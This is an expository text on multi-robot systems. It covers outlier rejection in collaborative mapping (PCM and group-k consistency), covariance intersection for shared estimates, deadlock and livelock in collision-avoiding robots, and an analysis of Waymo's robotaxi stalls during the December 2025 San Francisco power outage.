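If the errors in the corridor are independent, their variances add. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m per measurement, the variance of the gap is 3 × 0.04 = 0.12. The squared gap divided by this variance is 0.81/0.12 = 6.75. Noise alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the team should reject the loop. With a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the ratio is 3.0 and the loop passes. Least squares would then correct each measurement by 0.3 m, which happens to recover the true positions. If one measurement had been 0.9 m off and the others exact, the same correction would have added a 0.3 m error to each of the two exact measurements.

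For full poses, the ratio becomes εᵀΣ⁻¹ε, where ε is the gap and Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes the variance in each direction and how the errors vary together. If the noise is Gaussian, this quantity follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the pose has, so engineers can choose a threshold without knowing anything about the building.

The test gets weaker as loops get longer. With 30 measurements instead of three, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the same threshold accepts gaps of up to 3.2 m.

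### Keeping the largest set of matches that agree

False matches are a bigger problem than noise. *Perceptual aliasing* occurs when two places look so alike that a robot mistakes one for the other. The resulting error may be tens of metres, and averaging will not remove it.

Pairwise consistency maximization (PCM), a method from Mangelson and colleagues, checks candidate matches between the maps in pairs, forming a loop from each pair. The first match connects pose i of robot A to pose k of robot B, and the second connects pose j of A to pose l of B. The loop goes from k to i by the first match, along A's path to j, to l by the second match, and back along B's path to k. If the gap between the loop's start and end is below the threshold, the two matches are consistent.

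PCM repeats this for every pair and draws a graph in which each match is a point and a line joins each consistent pair. It then looks for the largest set of points that are all joined to one another, called a maximum clique. Suppose six candidate matches put B's origin 12.0, 12.2, 11.9, 31.0, 31.1 and 5.0 m from A's, and differences of up to half a metre count as consistent. PCM keeps the first three and discards the rest. Finding a maximum clique is NP-hard, which means the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially, but a fast approximate search found a set of the right size in 99% of 100,000 simulated cases.

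Mangelson and colleagues tested PCM on 81 versions of a synthetic city map. Each version had 15 true matches, 90 random false ones and two internally consistent groups of five false matches. They compared PCM with RANSAC, which keeps the matches that fit one chosen match; SCGP, which finds a cluster of similar matches; and DCS, which gives less weight to matches that fit the current map poorly.

| | True matches kept | False matches kept | Mean squared position error (m²) |
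|---|---|---|---|
| PCM | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.28 |
| RANSAC, stricter threshold | 99.8% | 0.6% | 5.7 |
| RANSAC, looser threshold | 97.4% | 1.9% | 183 |
| SCGP | 66.8% | 5.1% | 623 |
| DCS | 0% | 0% | 183,078 |

DCS had no initial estimate of how the maps fitted together, so it switched off every match. The stricter version of RANSAC accepted fewer than one false match per map on average, but its error was still 20 times that of PCM.

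Another test of PCM used recordings from a wheeled robot on the University of Michigan campus, treating two sessions as two robots. PCM kept all ten matches labelled true and three of the 98 labelled false, and those three turned out to be real matches with the wrong label. The offset between the merged maps was still wrong by about 20 m (the root of a mean squared error of 387 m²).

### When the false matches outnumber the true ones

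PCM relies on the true matches forming a larger consistent set than any group of false ones as matches accumulate. The synthetic city met this condition by construction, with 15 true matches and false matches in groups of five.

A long corridor with identical, evenly spaced doors may not satisfy this condition. Suppose robot A has seen doors 1 to 10 and robot B has seen doors 6 to 15. If their maps are aligned correctly, they share five doors. If B's map is shifted so that door 6 lies on door 1, all ten doors match, and the ten false matches agree with one another perfectly. PCM would choose them over the five true ones. Because every loop closes, neither a stricter threshold nor checking all ten matches together would help.

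The team needs information that the repetition does not affect. *Wi-Closure* (Wang, Kemmeren and colleagues, 2023) gets it from the robots' radio signals, which reveal roughly how far apart two robots are and in which direction. The system considers a match only if the signals suggest that the two poses were close together. When two robots mapped an unfinished 25 by 23 m floor with identical pillars, DiSCo-SLAM, an existing mapping system, had an average error of 17.6 m. Adding the radio measurements reduced the error to 1.9 m. The filter cut the candidate matches from 1,848 to 119, of which 115 were true, but it also discarded 15% of the true matches.

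Wang and colleagues do not say whether their baseline used PCM, so the experiment shows how much damage repetition does but not how well PCM handles it. They cite earlier work in which mapping failed catastrophically despite PCM. Their own system also relies on PCM to separate direct radio signals from those that bounce off walls, and it picked out all three direct paths from among 17 reflections.

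### Checks on groups of three or four

Sometimes two measurements contain too little information to contradict each other. Suppose a robot measures its distance to a beacon from each corner of a triangle with 10 m sides, and gets 8 m every time. Each reading places the beacon on a circle around that corner. Any two of the circles cross, so every pair of readings is consistent. But only the centre of the triangle is equally far from all three corners, and it is 5.8 m from each, so no position fits all three readings.

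In *Group-k consistent measurement set maximization via maximum clique over k-uniform hypergraphs* (2024), Forsgren, Kaess and colleagues therefore extend PCM to groups of k measurements. A set is group-k consistent if every group of k measurements in it passes the check. For distances on a plane, they use k = 4, so that three readings locate the beacon and the fourth tests the result. For single-camera matches, they use k = 3. One camera can show the direction between two poses but not the distance, so two matches are needed to recover the scale and the third tests it.

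Checking larger groups of measurements greatly reduced errors on real data. An underwater vehicle had taken between 400 and 600 distance readings to each of four beacons. For a hard test, Forsgren and colleagues selected 80 bad readings and 20 good ones per beacon. Checking the readings in groups of four gave beacon locations with an error of 4.7 m, compared with 90 m for pairs. In a test with camera recordings from the Michigan campus, only 25 of 267 candidate matches were true. Checking the matches in groups of three gave a merged map with an error of 25 m, compared with 355 m for pairs.

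In a simulated version of the camera test, however, both methods had errors between 1.2 and 1.4 m. Forsgren and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer paths in the real sessions, along which uncertainty builds up and more false pairs pass the test. The simulated robots recorded about 500 poses each, while the real sessions had more than 23,000 and 29,000.

Larger groups also take longer to check. A hundred measurements contain 4,950 pairs but 3.9 million groups of four. Checking pairs first, then groups of three made up of consistent pairs, then groups of four, cut the time for 110 simulated measurements from 13.9 s to 0.24 s. Finding the largest consistent set is slower still. In the camera test, the exact search took five and a half days, though an approximate search found the same set in under six minutes. Group-k consistency remains an approximation, because a contradiction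 can involve more than k measurements.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

PCM is still a standard remedy. *3D Foundation Model-Based Loop Closing for Decentralized Collaborative SLAM* (2026) lists it beside graduated non-convexity, which solves an easier version of the mapping problem first and then restores the original step by step. *TACO* (2026), which presents another framework for rejecting bad measurements, describes PCM as approximating joint consistency by checking measurements in pairs. *DRACo-SLAM2* (2025) applies a group-wise check to teams of underwater robots that use sonar, where repeating patterns cause false matches.

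Accuracy still depends heavily on the terrain and on how much the robots' routes overlap. *CU-Multi* (2025) provides outdoor recordings for four robots. On one of its routes, DiSCo-SLAM had errors of 7.7, 5.0, 14.4 and 18.9 m for the four robots. It found matches quickly between the first two, whose routes overlapped a lot, and more slowly between the first and fourth, whose routes overlapped less.

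*HERCULES* (2026) tests mapping systems in simulated cities, deserts and forests. ROMAN, a system that matches recognisable objects, aligned every pair of robots of the same type except a pair of drones in the forest. The test counted any error below 5 m as success, which may be accurate enough for searching a forest but not for driving through a doorway. Pairs of different types, such as a drone and a ground robot, see the same objects from very different angles and tend to be harder to align. Real terrain can be just as difficult. *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments* (2026) reports that places resembling the surface of another planet have few distinctive features, and that dust and changing light degrade the images.

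### Counting the same evidence twice

All these tests depend on the robots knowing how uncertain their estimates are. A team can lose track of this by sharing information.

Suppose A estimates that a door is 10 m along the corridor and B estimates 14 m. Both estimates have a variance of 4, and their errors are independent. The standard rule for combining independent estimates adds the reciprocals of their variances:

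1/P = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2

B therefore gets a variance of 2 and, weighting the estimates equally, a position of 12 m. This is correct. B sends the result to A, and A combines it with its own estimate by the same rule:

1/P = 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4

A now has a position estimate of 11.33 m with a variance of 1.33. The variance should still be 2, because the team has made no new measurement. The new estimate is the average of 10, 10 and 14, because A has counted its own estimate twice. This uneven weighting also makes the estimate slightly worse, raising its real variance from 2 to 2.22.

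If they keep exchanging results this way, the variance they report falls to 0.8, then 0.5, then 0.31. They would then report the door's position with a standard deviation of about half a metre, when even the best combination of their data has a standard deviation of 1.4 m. They might reject a correct measurement from a third robot because it differed from theirs by 2 m.

With only two robots, a perfect reasoner in A's place would remember the estimate it sent to B and could subtract it from what B sends back. In a larger team, A's estimate may return through C and D, mixed with other data. A could then separate the old information from the new only if every message included a record of the measurements it was based on. These records grow with the size of the team, and members of a federation may not want to share them.

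### Covariance intersection

In 1997, Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection, a rule that is safe without such records. Its derivation is short for a single quantity.

Let a and b be two estimates with variances Pₐ and P_b, and let their errors have an unknown covariance P_ab. Any weighted average ka + (1 − k)b has the variance

V = k²Pₐ + (1 − k)²P_b + 2k(1 − k)P_ab

The covariance cannot exceed √(PₐP_b), so V is at most (k√Pₐ + (1 − k)√P_b)². For any number ω between 0 and 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

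V ≤ k²Pₐ/ω + (1 − k)²P_b/(1 − ω)

The right-hand side is the variance one would get from two independent estimates with the larger variances Pₐ/ω and P_b/(1 − ω). The best choice of k is therefore the standard one for independent estimates, and it gives

1/P = ω/Pₐ + (1 − ω)/P_b

The robot therefore inflates both variances and then combines the estimates as if they were independent. The combined variance never understates the real one, however much information the estimates share. When estimating several quantities, the robot uses covariance matrices instead of variances and chooses the ω that makes the combined uncertainty smallest.

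When A receives B's result, Pₐ is 4 and P_b is 2, so 1/P = ω/4 + (1 − ω)/2. 1/P is largest at ω = 0, which gives a variance of 2, so A correctly adopts B's position of 12 m unchanged. Further exchanges would not change the estimate.

Covariance intersection loses precision when the estimates really are independent. If B had used it for the first combination, the formula would have given 1/P = ω/4 + (1 − ω)/4 = 1/4. The variance would have stayed at 4 instead of falling to 2, so B would have gained nothing from A's measurement. For a single quantity, the combined variance can never be lower than the smaller of the two original variances.

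The loss matters less when the robots know different things. Suppose A knows a landmark's east–west position with a variance of 1 and its north–south position with a variance of 9, and B's variances are the reverse. Covariance intersection with ω = ½ gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions. The standard rule would give 0.9 if the estimates are independent, but 1.8 is still far better than the 9 each robot had in its weaker direction. Designers can also reduce the loss by applying the standard rule to fresh sensor readings that they know to be independent and using covariance intersection only for estimates from other robots.

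The guarantee holds only if the input variances are not understated. If A has already counted its estimate twice and reports a variance of 1.33, covariance intersection does not correct the error and carries it into the merged estimate.

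## Robots that avoid collisions and block each other

Robots that agree on a map and on each robot's position can still block one another. Two robots that meet head-on in a corridor can both keep a safe distance, as their software requires, and stand facing each other indefinitely. Robotaxis also blocked one another during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

### A filter on the preferred velocity

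Many robots have one program that chooses a velocity towards the goal and another that corrects this velocity to avoid collisions. A *control barrier function* is a way of building the second program so that it comes with a guarantee. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, define the function for each pair of robots as

h = distance² − D²

where D is the minimum safe distance. The value of h is positive if the robots are further apart than D, zero at exactly D, and negative if they are too close. The robots must keep the rate of change of h at or above −γh, where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. This means h can shrink by at most a fixed proportion per second, so it can approach zero but never cross it.

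The rate of change of h is 2 × distance × the rate of change of the distance. The rule therefore allows the robots to close in on each other at a combined speed of at most γh/(2 · distance). Neither robot knows what velocity the other is about to choose, so they split the allowance equally. Each may approach at no more than

γh/(4 · distance)

This limit applies only to the part of a robot's velocity that points at the other robot. The filter picks the permitted velocity closest to the preferred one. If the preferred velocity is permitted, the filter leaves it unchanged. If it isn't permitted and only one other robot is near, the filter reduces the approach speed to the limit and leaves sideways motion unchanged.

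An equal split of the avoidance effort suits identical robots. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* that a car-like robot, which cannot move sideways, may be physically unable to do its half. Its filter then has no permitted velocity to choose from. They give the more manoeuvrable robot a larger share. They report more completed tasks and fewer safety violations than comparable methods in simulations with up to 30 robots and tests on five real ones.

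### Safe but stuck

Suppose D is 1 m, γ is 1 per second, and two robots drive straight at each other, each preferring a speed of 0.5 m/s. The filters start to act when the robots are 2.41 m apart.

| Distance | h | Highest approach speed of each robot | Time since the filters began to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.41 m | 4.83 | 0.50 m/s | 0 s |
| 1.5 m | 1.25 | 0.21 m/s | 1.4 s |
| 1.1 m | 0.21 | 0.05 m/s | 3.1 s |
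| 1.01 m | 0.02 | 0.005 m/s | 5.5 s |

After ten seconds, the robots are a tenth of a millimetre from the limit and almost stationary. They have both obeyed the filter exactly, but they will not reach their destinations. The filter does not steer them around each other because each robot's preferred velocity has no sideways component, and adding one would move the robot's actual velocity further from the preferred one.

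Computer scientists distinguish *safety*, which means that nothing bad happens, from *liveness*, or progress, which means that something good eventually happens. The filter guarantees only safety. It treats the distance as a constraint and the goal as a preference, so a robot that never left its charger would satisfy the constraint. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of encounters in doorways, corridors and similar places, notes that most navigation methods also treat safety as a constraint and progress as a preference.

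Progress is also harder to check. A collision can be seen immediately, but robots that have stood still for a minute might still start moving again. The robots in the example never stop completely, so software that detects deadlocks has to use a threshold, such as a very low speed far from the goal.

The result of the replacement test depends on how we define the robots' role, as it did for the Mars Polar Lander. If the role is to find the permitted velocity closest to the preferred one, the test clears both robots, because there is only one right answer and a perfect reasoner would give it too. If the role is to reach the goal, a perfect reasoner in either robot's place would drive around the other, given enough room. The test still doesn't show which robot is at fault, because replacing either one would end the blockage. Replacing both might not, because they could swerve to the same side.

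### Two robots in a line and three in a triangle

Grover and colleagues define a robot as deadlocked if its filter returns a velocity of zero before the robot has reached its goal. They prove that two robots always deadlock if they and their goals lie on one line and each goal is beyond the other robot. Increasing one robot's desired speed doesn't prevent this. Its filter may start to act earlier, but once both filters are active, each robot moves at the limit, which does not depend on its desired speed.

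A deadlock can be described as a balance of forces. Each robot's goal pulls it forward, and any robot at exactly the safe distance pushes it back. With two robots, the forces can cancel only if they act along the same line, so the set of deadlocks has measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen arrangement has zero probability of being in it.

Such a deadlock is also unstable, at least in this simple model, where robots can change velocity instantly. Suppose the line between the two robots is tilted by a small angle θ from their direction of travel. The filters remove the motion along the line, but the robots still move across it in opposite directions, each at a speed of v sin θ. The pair therefore turns at a rate of 2v sin θ/D. With v = 0.5 m/s and D = 1 m, a tilt of one degree grows to 90° in about five seconds, and the robots slide past each other. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026),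 in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, cite a similar result by Jankovic, Santillo and Wang, who found that the two-robot deadlock is an unstable saddle, a state that attracts the robots from some directions and repels them in others.

Three robots can block each other much more firmly than two. Grover and colleagues prove that three identical robots deadlock if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and each has its goal directly across the centre. They stop in a smaller triangle with sides of length D. Each robot has two neighbours, 60° apart, and may not move closer to either. If its preferred velocity points anywhere between them, the closest permitted velocity is zero. The preferred velocity can therefore point up to 30° to either side of the triangle's centre and the robot will still be stuck. After a small push,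 the three robots settle back into a triangle.

Experiments with small wheeled Khepera IV robots fit this explanation. Grover and colleagues found that two robots deadlocked only if they faced each other perfectly. Sensor noise made this so hard to arrange that the team had to start the two-robot tests in an artificial deadlock. Three robots did deadlock, and someone had to intervene by hand.

Three robots can also block each other in a chain, with the middle one at the safe distance from both others. Grover and colleagues never observed this, perhaps because each end robot has only one neighbour and must point exactly at it. The number of possible patterns grows quickly with the number of robots. There are four for three robots, 18 for four and, by their lower bound, almost two million for ten.

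Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, write that deadlocks remain stable under purely local control. By the calculations above, this is true of the triangle but not of two robots on an open floor. But if two robots met in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other, the walls would hold them in place.

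### When both robots step aside

Robots can also fail by moving out of the way too readily. Some planners use *velocity obstacles*, the velocities that would lead to a collision if the other robots kept their current velocities. Suppose two robots are driving towards each other and their paths must be at least 1 m apart. Each assumes that the other will go straight on, so it swerves by the full metre. If both swerve to their own right, their paths are 2 m apart. Each then calculates that it could go straight again without a collision, so both turn back and the conflict returns. If they swerve to the same side of the corridor, they still face each other, and both may then try the other side.

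Engineers call repeated adjustment without progress *livelock*. Each robot responds correctly to what it detects but does not account for the other robot responding too. Internet networks can oscillate similarly when they choose routes by private policies.

*Reciprocal velocity obstacles* correct the assumption by having each robot do half of the avoiding. A and B each swerve by 0.5 m, which puts their paths 1 m apart. If A returned to its old course, the gap would shrink to 0.5 m, so A stays on its new course, and so does B. Grover and colleagues describe the method as immune to the oscillations of the original. Both robots must follow the same rule and pass on matching sides, because if both swerve towards the same wall, their paths get no further apart.

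An extension called ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance) handles many robots at once. Each neighbour rules out a half-plane of velocities, and the robot takes the remaining velocity closest to its preferred one. This is very similar to the barrier filter and has the same weakness. Sharing responsibility stops the oscillation, but Chandra and colleagues report that ORCA and its variants can stall in head-on corridor and doorway encounters unless another rule breaks the symmetry.

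### Random nudges and fixed priorities

The simplest way to break the symmetry is a small random push. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, consider this feasible for two robots because so few arrangements are deadlocks. They also cite simulations in which small perturbations prevented deadlock in symmetric encounters. But a push isn't guaranteed to work, because the filter that caused the deadlock resumes operating afterwards and may cause another. A push can also bring the robots closer than the safe distance, though a designer can avoid this by perturbing the preferred velocity before filtering it.

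A fixed priority order determines in advance which robot goes first. When two robots approach a doorway with free space on both sides, this prevents deadlock as long as both have the order and the first robot works. If the first breaks down before it reaches the doorway, the second waits even though the doorway is clear. In a narrow corridor, the first robot can use its right of way only if the second can back out.

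Priority has drawbacks even when it works. Chandra and colleagues note that planners that handle robots one after another are fast, but robots late in the order wait too long. The right order may also be unknown. An ambulance robot should go before a delivery robot, but robots with different owners may keep their priorities private. Some systems therefore have robots bid for the right of way in an auction. This can lengthen some robots' journeys, and it requires a mechanism that all the bidders accept.

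### Turning around each other

Robots that block each other can follow a rule about direction instead of one about order. In Grover and colleagues' method, the robots first use the ordinary filter. If their speeds fall below a threshold while they are still far from their goals, they rotate around their common centre, keeping exactly the safe distance apart, until they have swapped places. They then drive to their goals without the filter, because the distance between them can no longer shrink.

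Grover and colleagues prove that robots using this method will reach their goals and will not deadlock again. In the 2019 version, where the robots control their acceleration, the proof assumes that the goals are further apart than the safe distance and that the robots approach them without overshooting. The method also worked in demonstrations with two and three Khepera robots, but these did not measure how often it succeeds. The method covers only two robots or a triangle of three, because larger teams can block each other in too many patterns for the same approach to handle.

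The robots also need room to turn. Two robots that are each 0.8 m wide and stay 1 m apart sweep out a circle 1.8 m across, which is wider than many corridors.

A simpler version, the right-hand rule, biases every robot's motion clockwise and uses the barrier filter to keep that motion safe. Chandra and colleagues consider it one of the more invasive remedies, because a fast robot may have to slow down suddenly for one that the rule happens to favour.

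### A matrix of yielding preferences

Rostomyan and colleagues avoid a fixed order by building preferences into the controller's objective. Their robots drive along straight corridors that cross, and at most one robot may be in the crossing zone at a time. A central controller collects every robot's position and speed and chooses all the accelerations together. It balances two costs: how far each acceleration is from the one the robot would prefer, and a coupling cost that depends on a *yielding matrix*. For two robots with accelerations u₁ and u₂, the coupling cost is, apart from a constant,

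(q₁₂ + q₂₁)u₁u₂ + uₘ(q₁₂ − q₂₁)(u₁ − u₂)

Here uₘ is the strongest braking, a negative number. If q₁₂ is larger than q₂₁, the second term favors robot 1 accelerating more than robot 2, so robot 2 tends to yield. This happens even before a collision threatens, when an ordinary filter would not yet have changed either robot's velocity.

The controller cannot deadlock before the first robot clears the crossing, provided that every robot is trying to move when all have stopped and one robot outranks all the others in the matrix. At a complete standstill, the safety constraint does not restrict acceleration, and the coupling cost favours the top-ranked robot, which starts to move unless another robot is already doing so. The guarantee does not cover deadlocks after the first robot has cleared the crossing. With three or more robots, a designer would probably want a complete ranking, so that one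 of the robots still waiting always outranks the rest.

The evidence consists of simulations with two robots. Both robots started 30 m from the centre of the crossing and aimed for 3 m/s. With q₁₂ = 2 and q₂₁ = 1, robot 1 crossed first, and swapping the two values reversed the order. There were no collisions, and each decision took 1.4 milliseconds on average. In another run, robot 1 had precedence but failed 10 m from the centre and braked hard. Robot 2 had been yielding but then went first, which it could not have done under a fixed order. If robot 1 fails inside the crossing, robot 2 stops safely at the edge but makes no progress.

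The method changes only the robots' speed, so it cannot get two robots past each other when they meet head-on in a corridor. It also requires identical robots and a central controller.

Sinhmar and colleagues use no central controller, messages or ranking of the robots. Each robot keeps to its path and has an internal number that makes it speed up when positive and slow down when negative. The number responds to small differences in when the robots would reach the contested area. As a conflict becomes urgent, feedback through the robots' own motion amplifies these differences. The robot that is slightly ahead speeds up and the other slows down, which widens the gap between them. The researchers derive conditions on sensing range, response times and braking under which a group of any size avoids both deadlock and livelock, and support this with large simulations and hardware experiments. However,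 robots that meet head-on still have to plan new paths.

### What happens in doorways and corridors

The largest improvement that Chandra and colleagues report comes from ORCA-MAPF, which switches between local and joint planning. Each robot uses ORCA until its average speed drops below a threshold. The robots nearby then share their positions and goals, divide the area into a grid, and each solve the same path-finding problem for the whole group. Since they start from the same data, they all get the same plan. In some tests, this raised the success rate from 15% to 99%, though the survey also calls this figure a safety rate, so it is not quite clear what the tests counted. The method requires the robots to be able to communicate when they are stuck.

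Methods with a mathematical guarantee against deadlock tend to handle only a few robots. Grid planners can handle thousands, but they simplify movement to steps between cells. The limit on robot numbers may matter less than it seems, because a typical encounter in a doorway or corridor involves only two to four robots, even in a large fleet. How well a method works when many robots meet at the same bottleneck matters more.

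Avoiding collisions is harder with real sensors and around people. Barrier filters need accurate positions, and computing them from dense camera or laser data takes much longer. Learned controllers can work from less precise information, but usually come without a guarantee against collisions. A person in a doorway has not agreed to follow the robots' rules, such as taking half of the responsibility for avoiding a collision or turning clockwise, so the robot has to predict what the person will do. Chandra and colleagues doubt that prediction methods tested on sparse crowds will work as well where people weave past and yield to one another.

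## Waymo's fleet in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Vehicles on opposite sides of a city can't detect each other, but they can still hold each other up if they depend on the same people for help. This happened to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent more requests for help than its staff could promptly answer, and some cars stood still in traffic while they waited.

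### What a car does at a dark signal

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and then take turns to cross. In some cases, a car first sends a request to a human remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the assistants answer specific requests and don't drive the cars or monitor them continuously. The car's software can accept or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, or about one for every 43 of the fleet's 3,000 vehicles.

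A small staff is enough if cars rarely need help and need it at different times. On a normal day, one car's trouble with roadworks doesn't make a car across town more likely to need help, but a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

Waymo adopted the confirmation rule when it was starting out. At the *Prehearing Conference* (2026) of the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, Waymo's lawyer said the company had deliberately biased the rule towards asking for confirmation. The rule had worked in earlier, smaller outages.

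### From the first dark signals to the suspension

The power cut followed a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* puts the start at about 1:09 pm, but Waymo (2026), in written answers to the commission, dates the first dark signals to noon. According to Waymo, its cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals for several hours. It began returning cars to their depot at about 3 pm, but only because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Answers slowed, and some cars remained at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and told its cars to park or return.

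The city's records show problems earlier in the day. According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the first firefighters to reach the substation, at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it. Emergency dispatchers started calling Waymo's hotline for first responders at around 3 pm. The backlog began at 5 pm, so it cannot explain why the car at the substation had stopped by 2:20 pm.

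A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance that was dispatched at 5:14 pm and arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked Grant Avenue, on the route to a fire. A dispatcher called the hotline about it at 5:43 pm and was still on hold ten minutes later. Meanwhile, Mayor Daniel Lurie was texting Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about a car on the same street. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that she replied at 8:24 pm that all the places he had listed were clear and that her teams had cleared them before 7 pm.

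The suspension did not solve the problem immediately. The city received the most reports of stopped cars between 6 and 8 pm. Cars still had to find somewhere to park or drive back through the affected streets. At a hearing on the outage held by the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said the company had not immediately cancelled trips in progress because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. The Voice of San Francisco also reports that he admitted Waymo's delay in communicating with the city was "unacceptable".

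### Stoppages are not vehicles

The main figures are easy to confuse. The first comes from *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which Waymo published three days after the outage. The next three come from Waymo's answers to the commission, and the last two come from the city.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed that Saturday |
| 829 | Waymo cars that operated in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm |
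| 1,593 | Stops of at least two minutes in that area and period |
| At most 63 | Stops that ended with a person retrieving the car |
| 31 | Calls from dispatchers to Waymo's hotline, lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in total |
| 53 minutes | Longest of these calls, with most of the time spent on hold |

The 829 robotaxis in the area stopped 1,593 times in total, an average of nearly two stops per car. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, mistakenly writes in its summary of the March hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

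The figure also does not show how many cars were waiting for an assistant at a dark signal. The commission's definition covers stops where a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says the total may include cars waiting in ordinary traffic or behind another stationary vehicle. The total also leaves out all shorter stops. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), which wants to limit the number of robotaxis, points out that these can also cause long tailbacks.

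Officials said at the hearing that people had to move more than 60 Waymo vehicles (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This fits Waymo's statement that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, which leaves at most 63 stops where they did not. Some of these cars were already parked out of the way, so not all of them blocked traffic. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved, while the city counts at least four.

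The city also identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city believes it missed many more incidents because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

### A queue that no car can see

Waymo has not published the number of requests, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the assistants can answer 70 requests a minute and normally receive 50, so every car gets a prompt answer. Then a blackout raises requests to 100 a minute, and the queue grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and the last will wait 300/70 minutes, or about four minutes and 17 seconds.

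If requests then fall back to 50 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 20 a minute and takes another 15 minutes to clear. Such a delay may partly explain why the city's reports peaked after the suspension, although people may also have been slow to report what they saw. A real queue would not keep growing at a constant rate, because a waiting car does not send new requests from other junctions.

Each request is prudent, since a car that is unsure about a dark junction gets a second opinion, normally with very little delay. But once there is a queue, each request also delays every later one by almost a second. The cars don't have this information because each observes only the junction in front of it. The assistants' time is a shared limit that no single car controls, much like a joint budget among language-model agents.

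By the replacement test, no individual car was at fault. A perfect driver in place of one car might never need to send a request, but this would remove only a few of the 1,000 sent in those ten minutes.

### Freeing the cars in the right order

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an early commentary on the outage, Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the pictured robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if their system treats each car as independent. Smith presents this as speculation, because Waymo has not explained how it manages its queue.

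In a hypothetical case, car A has stopped just beyond a junction and car B is waiting behind it to cross. B's request is first in the queue, so an assistant tells B to go, but A is in the way. After A gets an answer and leaves, B has to ask again, so the two cars use three answers instead of two. If this happened to every pair of cars in the earlier example, a third of the answers would be wasted. The assistants would free only 47 cars a minute, and the backlog after ten minutes would be about 530 instead of 300.

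Answering the car at the front first would avoid this, but the assistants would need to know which cars were behind which. Smith has seen the more general problem elsewhere in the industry, where poor handling of a queue can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

He also raises the possibility that the power cut brought down the wireless network, or that the cars rejected the assistants' advice. Waymo mentions neither in its account and attributes the delays to the backlog. Without Waymo's records, an outsider cannot tell whether either one also contributed.

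### Did the fault lie in one place?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the disruption an "operational management failure". In his view, Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having problems.

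Waymo runs the cars and the assistance service and makes the rules for both, so unlike the members of a federation, it had the authority to stop the whole fleet. It also had warnings. Traffic signals had been dark since noon, its own buildings had lost power by 3 pm, and the hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. A perfect manager with this information would probably have acted before 5:55 pm.

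It is harder to say how much earlier. At the March hearing, it emerged that PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic, and a manager who trusted them had some reason to keep the service going. Waymo introduced automatic alerts for a surge in requests only after the outage, so its managers may not have known about the surge as soon as it began. The replacement test gives the perfect manager only the information the real one had.

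A shortage of assistants is a less satisfactory explanation on its own, because the number needed depends on how often the cars request confirmation. In the invented queue, either 43% more capacity or 30% fewer requests would prevent the backlog. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that letting the cars proceed without confirmation could have resolved the jams. But a car might then misjudge a dangerous junction with nobody to correct it.

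The number of assistants probably mattered more than their location. At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines in an emergency. By Waymo's figures, the typical one-way delay is 250 milliseconds for assistants abroad and 150 for those in the United States. That difference is tiny compared with a wait of several minutes.

Koopman is probably right about who could most easily have prevented the jam, but no single part broke. The jam required a cautious rule, a large fleet and a staff sized for ordinary days. Waymo more or less concedes this in its account of the outage, which says it is refining its confirmation rules "to match our current scale". Keeping the rules matched to the fleet's scale was management's job, and no car or assistant could have done it alone.

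### What Waymo changed and what it has not disclosed

Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so it can respond sooner. In the invented queue, only 30 requests would be waiting if the alert came after one minute. The alert is a coherence check on the whole fleet, and it works because all the cars send their requests to one place.

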